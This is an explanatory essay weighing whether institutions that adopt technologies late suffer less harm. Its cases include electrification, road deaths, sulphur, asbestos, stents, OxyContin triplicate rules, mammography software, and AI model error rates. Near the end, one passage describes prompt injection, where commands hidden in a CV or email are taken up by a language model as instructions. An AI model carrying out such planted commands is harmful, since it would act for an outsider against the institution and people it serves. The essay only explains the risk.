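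In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that drove the machines through belts, so owners packed the machines around the shaft on several floors. When they switched to electricity, many first replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. David found that the spread of these smaller motors accounted statistically for about half of the speed-up in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

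Waiting to electrify made sense for a firm with a sound steam plant, because the old plant still earned money. Fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway had less reason to wait. A firm that waited until the one-floor layout was familiar would have avoided a false start, but this is only a plausible reading of David's account, because he did not track early and late adopters over the same number of years of use.

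Computers prompted the same puzzle. In 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later offered an explanation, the productivity J-curve (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm buys computers and assigns ten of the workers to redesign procedures and retrain staff. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are producing something valuable that isn't counted. Two years later all 100 are back at their usual work and make 115 units. Productivity now seems to jump, partly because of what the ten built earlier.

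Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official figure if the statistics had counted this hidden investment in hardware and software. Economists have since looked for the same dip in firms that adopt AI.

Late adopters seem to have chosen better than early ones during the J-curve's dip, but worse a few years later. The J-curve alone does not show whether a late adopter's own dip is shallower. That depends on whether it can copy the redesign, as French mill owners could from their neighbours, or has to work everything out for itself.

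### Countries that came late mostly stayed behind

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, argued in the 1950s that backward countries had an advantage. They could borrow the newest technology without paying to develop it, and could begin with large modern plants. Banks or the state could supply the capital that richer countries had built up privately. Germany's steel industry, for example, grew up after Britain's, but by 1913 it was making more than twice as much steel.

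Most latecomers did not do so well. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied how 25 major technologies of the past two centuries spread through 139 countries. They distinguish a country's adoption lag, which is how many years after invention a technology arrives, from its intensity of use, which is how much of the technology it ends up using relative to the size of its economy. On a graph of telephone lines over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down.

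The average adoption lag was 42 years. Lags shrank over the two centuries, most of all in poor countries, so new technologies now reach almost every country fairly soon. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology is wider for recent technologies than for old ones. On average, non-Western countries use a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones.

Incomes in the West were 1.9 times those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread of technology account for about 75% of that increase. Much of the effect came from technologies reaching other countries later in the nineteenth century, and from less intensive use of them after they arrived in the twentieth.

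This is only a weak test of Gerschenkron's idea, though the result seems to count against it. Comin and Mestieri assume that a country that gets a technology 40 years late also gets every improved version 40 years late, so latecomers in their model cannot start with the newest version, which is the advantage he had in mind. They also follow a standard classification that counts Japan as Western, so the best-known latecomer raises the average of the countries it was trying to catch up with.

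The comparison is even less informative about deliberate delay. Governments and firms in poor countries mostly lacked money, skills, roads or stable rule, and many of these countries were colonies with little say over adoption. A rich hospital that postpones a tool for two years has none of these handicaps. Comin and Mestieri allow for the effect of income on demand for technology but don't try to explain why use diverged. The only finding that might carry over is that in the twentieth century countries lost more by using a technology sparingly than by receiving it late.

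### Road deaths: latecomers repeated the curve

Cars are a good test of whether late adoption reduces harm, because by the time most of the world began to drive, engineers in rich countries had spent decades making driving safer.

R. J. Smeed, a British statistician, found the first regularity before any of that safety work had gone far. Smeed (1949), in *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*, compared accident rates in different countries and arrived at a rule that still carries his name. With N vehicles and P people, the yearly deaths per vehicle are roughly

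0.0003 × (N/P)^(−2/3)

Multiplying deaths per vehicle by vehicles per person (N/P) gives deaths per person, which are 0.0003 × (N/P)^(1/3). If a country goes from 10 vehicles per 1,000 people to 80, deaths per vehicle fall to a quarter while deaths per person double. The rule doesn't depend on the date, so if it holds, a country that starts driving in 1990 will have the same death rates as one that started in 1910 had at the same level of vehicle ownership.

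Smeed's rule, which predicts road deaths per vehicle from the number of vehicles per person, held rather well for India. The United States had about 35 vehicles per 1,000 people in 1916, when the National Safety Council counted about 8,200 road deaths, or 23 per 10,000 vehicles. India reached the same level of ownership in the late 1990s, when its police recorded around 80,000 deaths a year, or about 20 per 10,000 vehicles. Police miss many deaths, and the correction researchers usually apply to developing countries raises the figure to about 29, close to the 28 that Smeed's rule predicts. The vehicles were different, since most of India's were scooters and motorcycles, but India's corrected death rate was no lower than the American rate of eighty years earlier, despite the progress made elsewhere in between.

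Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, looked for progress over time more systematically, using data from 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. They split deaths per person into vehicles per person and deaths per vehicle, and estimated how each changed from year to year at a given level of income. The table shows these yearly changes from the version of their model that gives each region its own steady trend. The fourth column shows the change in deaths per vehicle that Smeed's rule would predict from the growth in vehicles alone.

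| Region | Vehicles per person | Deaths per vehicle | Deaths per vehicle, by Smeed's rule | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | +7.8% | −5.2% | −4.9% | +2.3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | +2.4% | −1.3% | −1.5% | +1.2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | +3.1% | −2.8% | −2.0% | +1.1% |
| East Asia and Pacific | +6.0% | −5.5% | −3.8% | +0.7% |
| High-income countries | +3.0% | −4.6% | −1.9% | −1.5% |

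Deaths per vehicle fell everywhere, but in India and Latin America they fell about as much as Smeed's rule predicts from the increase in driving alone, partly because a growing share of travellers rode in vehicles instead of walking beside them. The fall there is therefore weak evidence that latecomers benefited from safer cars. Rich countries did much better than the rule predicts. Vehicles also reached poor countries at lower incomes than before, so deaths per person at a given income went up. Kopits and Cropper prefer a version in which the trends slow over time, because steady trends forecast an absurd number of vehicles, but that version also forecasts deaths per person rising in India, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa and falling in rich countries.

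One study found that road deaths per person start to fall once income reaches about $8,600 a head in 1985 prices. Resources' *Traffic Death Around the World* says most European countries had reached roughly that income in the early 1970s. *National road casualties and economic development* reports that economic growth in richer countries cuts deaths but not the number of crashes or injuries.

Kopits and Cropper forecast 1.2 million road deaths worldwide in 2020 if past trends continued. *Setting local road death targets through urban scaling* (2026) puts the 2021 total at 1,163,469. The totals are close, but the forecast started from 723,000 deaths in 2000, and the World Health Organization later put that year's toll at over 1.1 million. Deaths therefore grew far less than the 66% Kopits and Cropper expected, while the number of vehicles at least doubled. Since 2000, countries that adopted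 cars late have probably done better as a group than they would have if past trends had continued.

Some late adopters of cars cut road deaths quickly. South Korea recorded 13,429 road deaths in 1991, or about 31 per 100,000 people, as high as the US rate in its worst year. By 2023 it had fewer than 2,600, or about 5 per 100,000. The US rate has fallen only from about 30 to 14 since 1937. Other late adopters still have high rates, such as Guinea, with 37 deaths per 100,000 in 2021.

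Safer cars existed, but carmakers did not have to sell them. In 2014 the safety organisation Global NCAP crash-tested the basic versions of five popular small cars sold in India. None had airbags, and all five got zero stars for adult protection.

When countries are compared at the same stage of car use, adopting cars late mostly delayed road deaths while deaths were rising. After that, it reduced them in countries whose governments enforced speed limits, seat belt laws and drink-driving laws.

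Hong Kong and Singapore came close to deliberately restraining car use. In 1999 Hong Kong had 80 vehicles per 1,000 people and Singapore 164, compared with 779 in the United States, and both were far below what their incomes would predict. Singapore has auctioned the right to own a car since 1990. Road deaths per person in Hong Kong fell by more than 60% between 1975 and 1998. Both cities limited the number of cars permanently rather than waiting for safer ones, and good public transport kept the harm of not having a car small.

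### Sulphur: a lower peak, where governments insisted

Steam engines, and later power stations, burned coal, which gives off sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and makes rain acidic. Rich countries emitted it for a century and a half before, in the 1980s and 1990s, they fitted their power stations with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Countries that industrialised later could therefore buy a technology that Britain did not have when it industrialised.

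Around 2000, some forecasters expected fast-industrialising countries to control sulphur sooner than earlier industrialisers had. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* cites Arnulf Grübler's argument that this was very probable, especially in densely populated countries.

Sulfur dioxide emissions peaked in 1973 in the United States and Germany and in 2006 in China, which industrialized later, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global anthropogenic sulfur dioxide emissions, 1750-2022*. China's peak per person was about one-fifth of Britain's, according to Our World in Data's *In many countries, people breathe the cleanest air in centuries* (2025). China's emissions have since fallen by three-quarters, even though it burns more coal than in 2006.

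China's emissions per person peaked lower partly because the country was poorer and burned less coal, about two tonnes per person in 2006 compared with about four in Britain in the mid-1950s. Per tonne of coal, China's emissions were perhaps half of Britain's or a little less, which is still a large reduction. But China's total emissions in 2006 were higher than the United States' had ever been, because China had so many more people.

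Comparisons across countries also suggest that sulphur emissions tended to fall over time, whether or not a country had long been burning coal. Anjum, Burke and colleagues (2014) found a strong downward trend that income growth did not explain, and no significant sign that emissions start to fall at any particular income. Stern estimated in *Reversal of the trend in global anthropogenic sulfur emissions* that world emissions fell by 22% in the 1990s, with declines in East and South Asia at the end of the decade.

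India doesn't fit the pattern neatly. Its emissions per person are a fraction of Britain's old level, but they are still rising, and only 8% of its coal capacity had scrubbers when Our World in Data reported on it. Scrubbers add roughly 10% to 30% to the capital cost of a coal plant, and most of the people who breathe the smoke don't own the plant. In July 2025 the Indian government exempted most plants from installing them. India had access to the same technology as China and, if anything, more of other countries' experience to learn from. Stern's *Beyond the Environmental Kuznets Curve* suggests measuring each country by its distance from the best available practice instead of by its income, and India is still far from that practice.

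Emissions per person can also make a latecomer's air look cleaner than it is. Our World in Data compares airborne particles in Delhi, at around 450 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre in the years to 2010, with a historical peak of 623 in London. Particles are a different pollutant and Delhi's have many sources, but their concentration was close to that in Victorian London.

Late adoption reduced the harm in China at a comparable stage of industrialisation. It has also kept the harm lower in India so far, but the harm there has yet to peak.

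### Asbestos: the harm moved

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and builders used it widely in the twentieth century. British factory inspectors documented lung scarring among asbestos textile workers as early as 1930. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that is almost always fatal. Scandinavian countries began to ban it in the 1980s, and the European Union has had a general ban since 2005.

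World asbestos use peaked at nearly five million tonnes a year around 1980 and fell to about two million by 2000. It then stayed near that level for more than a decade because growth in Asia offset declines elsewhere. According to US Geological Survey figures, India's use rose from about 145,000 tonnes in 2000 to more than 300,000 in the early 2010s, mostly for cheap cement roofing. Canada mined asbestos until 2011 and exported nearly all of it, while its own builders had largely stopped using it.

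People in India and Indonesia could read about what asbestos had done in Britain. Asbestos-free cement sheets were available, but they cost more. Asbestos companies could sell their product in any country that had not yet banned it, whereas a drug company has to show regulators that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Since 2006, a small group of governments has blocked the listing of white asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty that would then require exporters to obtain an importing country's informed consent.

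The test of equal length of use cannot give a final answer on asbestos, because mesothelioma usually takes 20 to 50 years to appear. Britain imported the most asbestos in the 1960s and 1970s, and about 2,500 people a year died of mesothelioma there in the 2010s. Ro-Ting Lin, Ken Takahashi and colleagues (2007) found that countries that had used more asbestos per person in the 1960s had more mesothelioma deaths after 2000. If India follows the same pattern, most of its deaths will come after 2030.

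Latecomers may have fewer deaths per tonne because they use almost only white asbestos. John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton (2000) estimated that, for the same exposure, blue asbestos causes about 500 times as many mesotheliomas as white, and brown asbestos about 100 times as many. The difference in risk is smaller for lung cancer, and the World Health Organization holds that all types cause cancer. The industry also argues that cement holds the fibres in place, which is true of a sheet on a roof but less so of one that a builder is sawing without a mask.

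So far the harm seems to have been delayed and shifted to other people. The harm per tonne also seems to have fallen somewhat, though nobody can yet measure that reduction. But countries that had used little asbestos before banning it escaped most of the harm. Being late helped them because they acted on what others had found out.

### Who gains from the safer version

French mill owners copied better layouts without a government requirement because the layouts made them money. Power companies had no such reason to buy scrubbers, which cost them money and help people downwind, so scrubbers spread only as far as governments require them. Airbags fall somewhere in between. They protect the buyer, who may not know the car lacks them or may prefer a lower price, but they don't protect pedestrians.

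Latecomers can get a safer product with little effort of their own, as car exhausts show. From 1992 European rules forced manufacturers to cut nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Our World in Data reports that cars on British roads now emit less than 15% as much of these gases per kilometre as they did in the late 1990s, and catalytic converters are now standard in most markets. Many poorer countries have adopted similar rules, which are much easier to enforce on a few carmakers than on millions of drivers. But a car with a clean exhaust can still kill as many pedestrians as older cars did, because speed limits, crossings and sober drivers don't come with it.

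It also matters how quickly the damage shows. A badly laid-out mill went bankrupt within years, and everybody nearby could see why. Asbestos workers fell ill decades later, often after the company had closed, and a late adopter looking only at its own workers would have seen nothing wrong.

An institution that waits is like the French mill owner when the later version saves it money or the supplier builds the improvement in for everyone. For protections that cost it money and mainly help outsiders, it is more like an Indian power station that could have bought a scrubber for years but did not.

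## What does medicine show about waiting for evidence?

Medicine offers cleaner comparisons than cars or asbestos do. Regulators in different places have let the same products onto the market at different times and under different rules, and registries of deaths and cancers record many of the outcomes. Waiting reduced harm in some of these cases, but in others people died waiting for products that worked.

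### Devices that reached Europe first

For years, makers of high-risk medical devices such as heart implants had to meet stricter requirements in the United States than in the European Union. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies checked that a device was safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wanted proof that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial. Makers therefore tended to launch in Europe first.

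Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 for 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that won European approval between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 devices that Europe approved first, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) that the United States approved first. After adjusting for time, type of device, approval route and company size, they estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

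So going first was riskier, but the study doesn't compare early and late use of the same device. Of the 232 devices, 103 had not won American approval, so the American rules filtered those out rather than delaying them. Companies also chose where to launch, and those with strong evidence may have been more ready to seek FDA approval first.

The wait for American approval varied widely. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives a median gap of one month for devices that took a lighter American route and about three years for those that needed a full new application. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at 27 heart devices newly approved in Europe and found a lag of three to seven years. Only seven of the 27 had American approval.

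An alert is also a poor measure of injury, since it may concern anything from a misprinted label to a failing implant. European records were also incomplete. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that researchers studying British alerts asked 192 manufacturers for details such as the trial data behind the approval, and four supplied them. Missing European reports would make Europe-first devices look safer than they were, so the true gap may be larger.

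Hospitals that waited for evidence on new medical devices in Europe often did not get it. Hwang et al. classed 75 devices approved there as major innovations. Results from the main trial had been published for 7% of them one year after approval and for 37% after five years.

### How long should a trial run?

A longer trial catches more bad products but also keeps good ones from patients for longer. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to find the best trial length for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. They used monthly prices and quantities from many American and European hospitals between 2004 and 2013.

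European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors, and stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. But 85% of the FDA-approved stents had a published trial, with 1,313 patients on average, while only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had one, with 280 patients on average. A trial's precision grows with the square root of its size, so the trials of FDA-approved stents were about twice as precise. Recruiting the extra patients took about nine more months.

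Grennan and Town then looked for signs that doctors were learning about the stents. Some stents on sale in Europe were in American trials at the time, and others weren't. Doctors were equally uncertain about both groups when they reached the market. European hospitals' use of the stents in American trials rose and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were finding out how good they were. Use of the other stents neither rose nor became steadier, even though hospitals were implanting them too.

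The two economists estimate from this that hospitals learned practically nothing about a stent by using it. They don't find that surprising, because nobody in Europe was systematically linking stents to patient outcomes. This complicates Gans's argument that wide use exposes harm, since use may do so only when someone is tracking the outcomes.

They used these estimates to model the trade-off between better information and later, fewer products. Total surplus, meaning the value to patients and makers after costs, was highest with trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Europe could have increased its surplus by 3% to 7% by requiring more testing. It was already benefiting from stricter American testing, since its surplus would have fallen by 6.4% if the United States had tested as little as Europe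 did.

The best trial length for a new stent was also longer when existing stents were better. Monitoring after approval could replace some of the wait. In the extreme case where monitoring taught doctors as much as a trial at no extra cost, surplus would rise by 15% to 18%.

The economists inferred a stent's value from doctors' choices, not directly from patients' health, though they checked their quality estimates against trial results. Both regimes required proof of safety, so the study cannot show what happens when a product skips safety testing.

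### OxyContin in five states

The US opioid crisis is the strongest test of whether slower adoption reduces harm or only postpones it. OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, went on sale nationwide in January 1996. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, promoted it to family doctors for long-term pain and falsely claimed it was less prone to abuse than other opioids.

Five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) made such drugs harder to prescribe by requiring doctors to use a triplicate form. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state monitoring agency. Doctors found the forms a nuisance and disliked the scrutiny.

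*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) draws on internal Purdue documents obtained from lawsuits and investigations. Purdue's focus groups found that doctors in triplicate states had little interest in OxyContin, and the resulting report recommended that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". By 2000, non-triplicate states were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as triplicate states.

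The researchers compared how overdose deaths changed after 1996 in the two groups of states. Before 1996, the trends were similar, and the triplicate states had higher death rates. The table shows how much more the death rate rose in the other states.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in states without triplicate rules | Increase over the rate expected with the rules | Triplicate rules in the five states |
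|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% | In force at the start, three ended |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% | Last ones ended by 2004 |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% | None |

The gap in deaths between the five states and the others kept widening after the rules had gone, reaching 11.3 deaths per 100,000 by 2017. If the rules had only delayed the harm, the five states should have started catching up. Alpert and her co-authors calculate that if the other states had had triplicate rules at the launch, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid deaths between 1996 and 2017. Roughly 200 million people lived in those states, so that comes to something like 185,000 lives.

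Selection effects are less of a worry here than in most comparisons of early and late adopters. The five states adopted their rules between 1939 and 1982, so none of them was responding to OxyContin. The states might still have differed in other ways, and the researchers checked for this. Hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that mostly fell outside the triplicate rules, sold at nearly identical rates in both groups. The result also held when they compared only the largest states, and no combination of five other states had such low growth in deaths in all three periods.

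The most telling comparison is with Indiana and Michigan, which dropped their triplicate rules in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch. Their overdose deaths then rose almost exactly as in states that had never had the rules, so a cautious medical culture left over from the forms can't explain why deaths rose less in states that kept them. The rule had to be in force when Purdue was deciding where to send its sales staff. The company concentrated on doctors who already prescribed the most, and after the launch most of them were in states without the rule. Between 2013 and 2016, doctors in those states still received 44% to 71% more in OxyContin-related payments per resident than doctors in states that had the rule at launch.

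The early difference in exposure led to further harm. In 2010 Purdue replaced the original pill with one harder to abuse, and many people who had misused the old one moved to heroin. Fentanyl, a far stronger opioid, later got into the heroin supply. Both drugs did more harm in the states that had adopted OxyContin most widely.

None of this shows that late adopters used the drug more safely. Use stayed lower in the five states because the sales campaign had largely skipped them. By the time they dropped their rules, doctors had also heard a good deal about the drug's abuse. The study measures OxyContin's harms but not the value of the pain relief it provided. There were also only five such states, and the researchers had no figures for Purdue's spending in each state at the launch.

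### Two kinds of software for reading mammograms

American clinics adopted software for finding breast cancer long before anyone knew whether it helped. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

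*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and linked them to cancer registries. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with the software and 91.4% without it. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it, though the researchers advise caution about that subgroup.

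Practice with CAD didn't improve the results, which were the same when Lehman and her colleagues left out each radiologist's first year of using it. Their study was observational, and radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult images, which would make it look worse than it was. Still, the study didn't show the gain that laboratory studies had suggested.

According to Health Imaging's *AIM*, a 2007 study had already linked computer-aided detection (CAD) to substantially more abnormal results and biopsies, without a significant increase in cancers found. Clinics kept installing it. By 2016 more than 92% of American imaging facilities used it, and Medicare stopped paying for it only in 2018, according to UCLA Health. Lehman and her co-authors estimated that it cost more than $400 million a year. Clinics had this evidence, but they were also paid for every scan, much as hospitals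 later received subsidies for buying electronic health records.

Sweden tested newer, AI-based software before deciding whether to adopt it for everyone. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

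*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and cleared healthy women equally often. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a harder test because many of them are aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a 12% lower rate, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI was no worse, meaning that it would raise the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The data ruled out a rise of more than 18%, so AI narrowly met that standard.

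The trial can also be used to estimate how much waiting harmed the women who did not get AI. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group, 76 more than the 262 in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 65 or so cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or in some cases never, because some cancers grow too slowly to cause trouble. So not using AI did harm, but probably less than 76 missed cancers would suggest. The trial has not shown how many lives AI screening saves.

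Waiting for more data strengthened the case for AI in one cancer-screening trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that after the first 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. With all the women included, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and the difference was clear. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

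The contrast with CAD doesn't isolate the effect of adoption speed, because the two tools are about twenty years apart and the newer one is probably much better. The Swedish results also may not hold elsewhere. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram and false alarms are more common, as a reader pointed out in a comment on cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter. A Korean study with one radiologist per image is somewhat reassuring, since AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

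Two American specialists, Christoph Lee and Joann Elmore, have urged their colleagues not to repeat the CAD episode with AI. "We have to do it differently this time," Lee said in UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit*.

### What late drugs cost

Economists have argued about the harm of non-use for more than fifty years, mostly over drugs. The argument grew out of a case in which caution worked. Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave pregnant women thalidomide, a sedative, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The United States avoided nearly all of this harm because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better safety data. In 1962 Congress responded to the disaster by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

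In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how the new requirement had affected patients. Based on the pattern before 1962, he calculated that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without it, but they introduced about 16. He concluded that patients had lost far more from having fewer new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was like a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

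The law did not cause all of that drop. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no such requirement at first, and found in 1978 that research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain over the 1960s. Something other than the American law was slowing research in both countries. When the FDA later reviewed some 3,400 products that it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it also found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

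In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new drugs reached British patients years before American ones, and he named the problem "drug lag." To estimate the harm from such a lag, a researcher needs to know how many deaths the drug prevents per patient, how many patients would have taken it each year, and how long the delay lasted.

In a Norwegian trial published in 1981, 152 of 939 heart attack survivors on a placebo died (16.2%), compared with 98 of 945 (10.4%) who took timolol, a beta-blocker, which slows the heart. The drug therefore prevented about 58 deaths per 1,000 patients over about a year and a half. If 100,000 people a year would have taken it, each year of delay would lead to about 5,800 more deaths.

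The length of the lag depends heavily on the starting point. The FDA approved timolol for this use within months of the trial, so the lag was short if measured from the first strong evidence on that drug. Critics measured from earlier, when European doctors were already prescribing beta-blockers. Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, so Americans also avoided those injuries by going without it. Its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s.

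Whether a delay is worth it depends on how likely the product is to be harmful and on how much good it would do. Let p be the probability that the product is harmful, q the probability that testing would expose this, and H the number of deaths that it would otherwise cause. Let B be the lives that a good product saves each year and T the length of the delay in years. Testing saves more lives than it costs when

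p × q × H > (1 − p) × B × T

Suppose that 5% of new drugs are harmful, that testing catches 80% of those, and that it takes two years. For a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year, the delay saves lives overall only if a harmful drug would kill more than 47,500 people. For a drug that would save ten lives a year because good alternatives exist, the threshold is 475 deaths. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why a regulator might approve a breakthrough quickly and require longer testing for the fifth drug of its kind. Hwang made the same point about devices to TCTMD.

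By most estimates, delay in the American system as a whole has done more harm than good. Dale Gieringer calculated in 1985 that FDA caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade, while its delays led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths. A 1992 law gave the FDA more money and set deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. Hurried approvals may also cause other harms.

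All such estimates assume that the drug works as well as people thought, and sometimes it doesn't. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats are associated with sudden death. A trial then found that 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Any estimate of the lives lost by withholding these drugs would have been wrong, because withholding them saved lives. Similarly, optimists expected CAD to find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women screened, which would have made refusing it look harmful.

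Regulators also hear much more about the harm from approving bad drugs than about the harm from delaying good ones. Patients injured by a bad drug know what happened, but people who die because a good drug is still under review don't know that it would have helped. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had never investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug.

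### What carries over to a bank or a school

An institution outside medicine can make the same calculation as a drug regulator, even if it has to guess the inputs. It needs a rough idea of how likely the tool is to do harm, whether waiting would reveal the harm, and what its public would lose in the meantime. It loses less by waiting if its current way of working is already good.

Like the European hospitals in the stent study, a bank that adopts an AI tool without counting its errors will learn little, and other banks that wait to see how it does will learn nothing from it. People can learn without formal trials, as surgeons do from their colleagues' failures, but only if somebody notices the failures and tells others.

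Medicine's institutions are harder to copy. Patients needed a prescription to get OxyContin legally, so requiring a paper form to prescribe it could slow its spread through a whole state. Pupils need no such permission to use a free chatbot. Death certificates and cancer registries let researchers find victims whom no hospital had reported, but banks and schools have no equivalent records. Few sectors have anything like a product recall to warn every user of a problem at once.

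AI products also change faster than medical ones. A drug is the same molecule ten years after its trial, whereas an AI supplier may replace its model several times a year. The full Swedish results came out almost five years after the first women joined the trial. If a trial of a general-purpose chatbot took that long, the supplier would have retired the product well before the results appeared. A chatbot in a school office may also have dozens of uses, each of which can fail in different ways, whereas a stent has only one use.

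Random assignment is the part of the Swedish trial that needs no regulator. A hospital group, a bank with hundreds of branches or a large school system could draw lots to decide which sites get a tool first, then count the same errors at all of them. That would remove the selection effect, as long as the late sites don't secretly start using the tool early.

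## What gets better while an institution waits?

An institution that waits depends on suppliers to improve the tools, lawmakers to write usable rules, and early adopters to let others see their mistakes. By late 2026 the tools had improved a great deal, but the most important European rules had been delayed by more than a year. Lessons from failures were reaching some people but missing many others.

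### Better tools, with mistakes that are harder to spot

AI models make far fewer factual errors than they used to, though the decline has not been steady. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. Four months later it reported that GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, produced about 80% fewer responses with factual errors than o3 did on typical ChatGPT questions. An institution that upgraded from o1 to o3 that spring may well have received more false statements for a while.

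Part of the improvement came from models declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. A small version of GPT-5 was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%, because it gave no answer to about half the questions. OpenAI researchers led by Adam Kalai argued in September 2025 that most tests had encouraged guessing, since a wrong answer and no answer both scored zero. In a bank or a hospital, a wrong answer usually does much more harm than no answer, so institutions that had held off gained a real improvement by waiting.

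Professional products make errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Varun Magesh and colleagues on legal research tools that look up real documents before answering. The tools still hallucinated, or presented false information as fact, 17% to 33% of the time. Magesh's team ran the tests in 2024, so today's rates are probably lower.

The errors that remain are often harder to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the company Harvey's test of AI-written legal briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points, dropped strong arguments, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Anyone can catch an invented case with a free lookup tool, but spotting a real case that doesn't support the argument takes careful reading, and spotting a needless concession takes a lawyer who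 knows the client. Harm may therefore fall more slowly than the number of errors.

A language model takes in its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as a single stream of text, so an outsider can hide a command in a CV or an email, and the model may carry it out. Security specialists call this prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Developers have made such attacks harder, but an institution that waits until they are impossible may never adopt AI.

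The price of using AI at a given level of ability has fallen sharply. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024.

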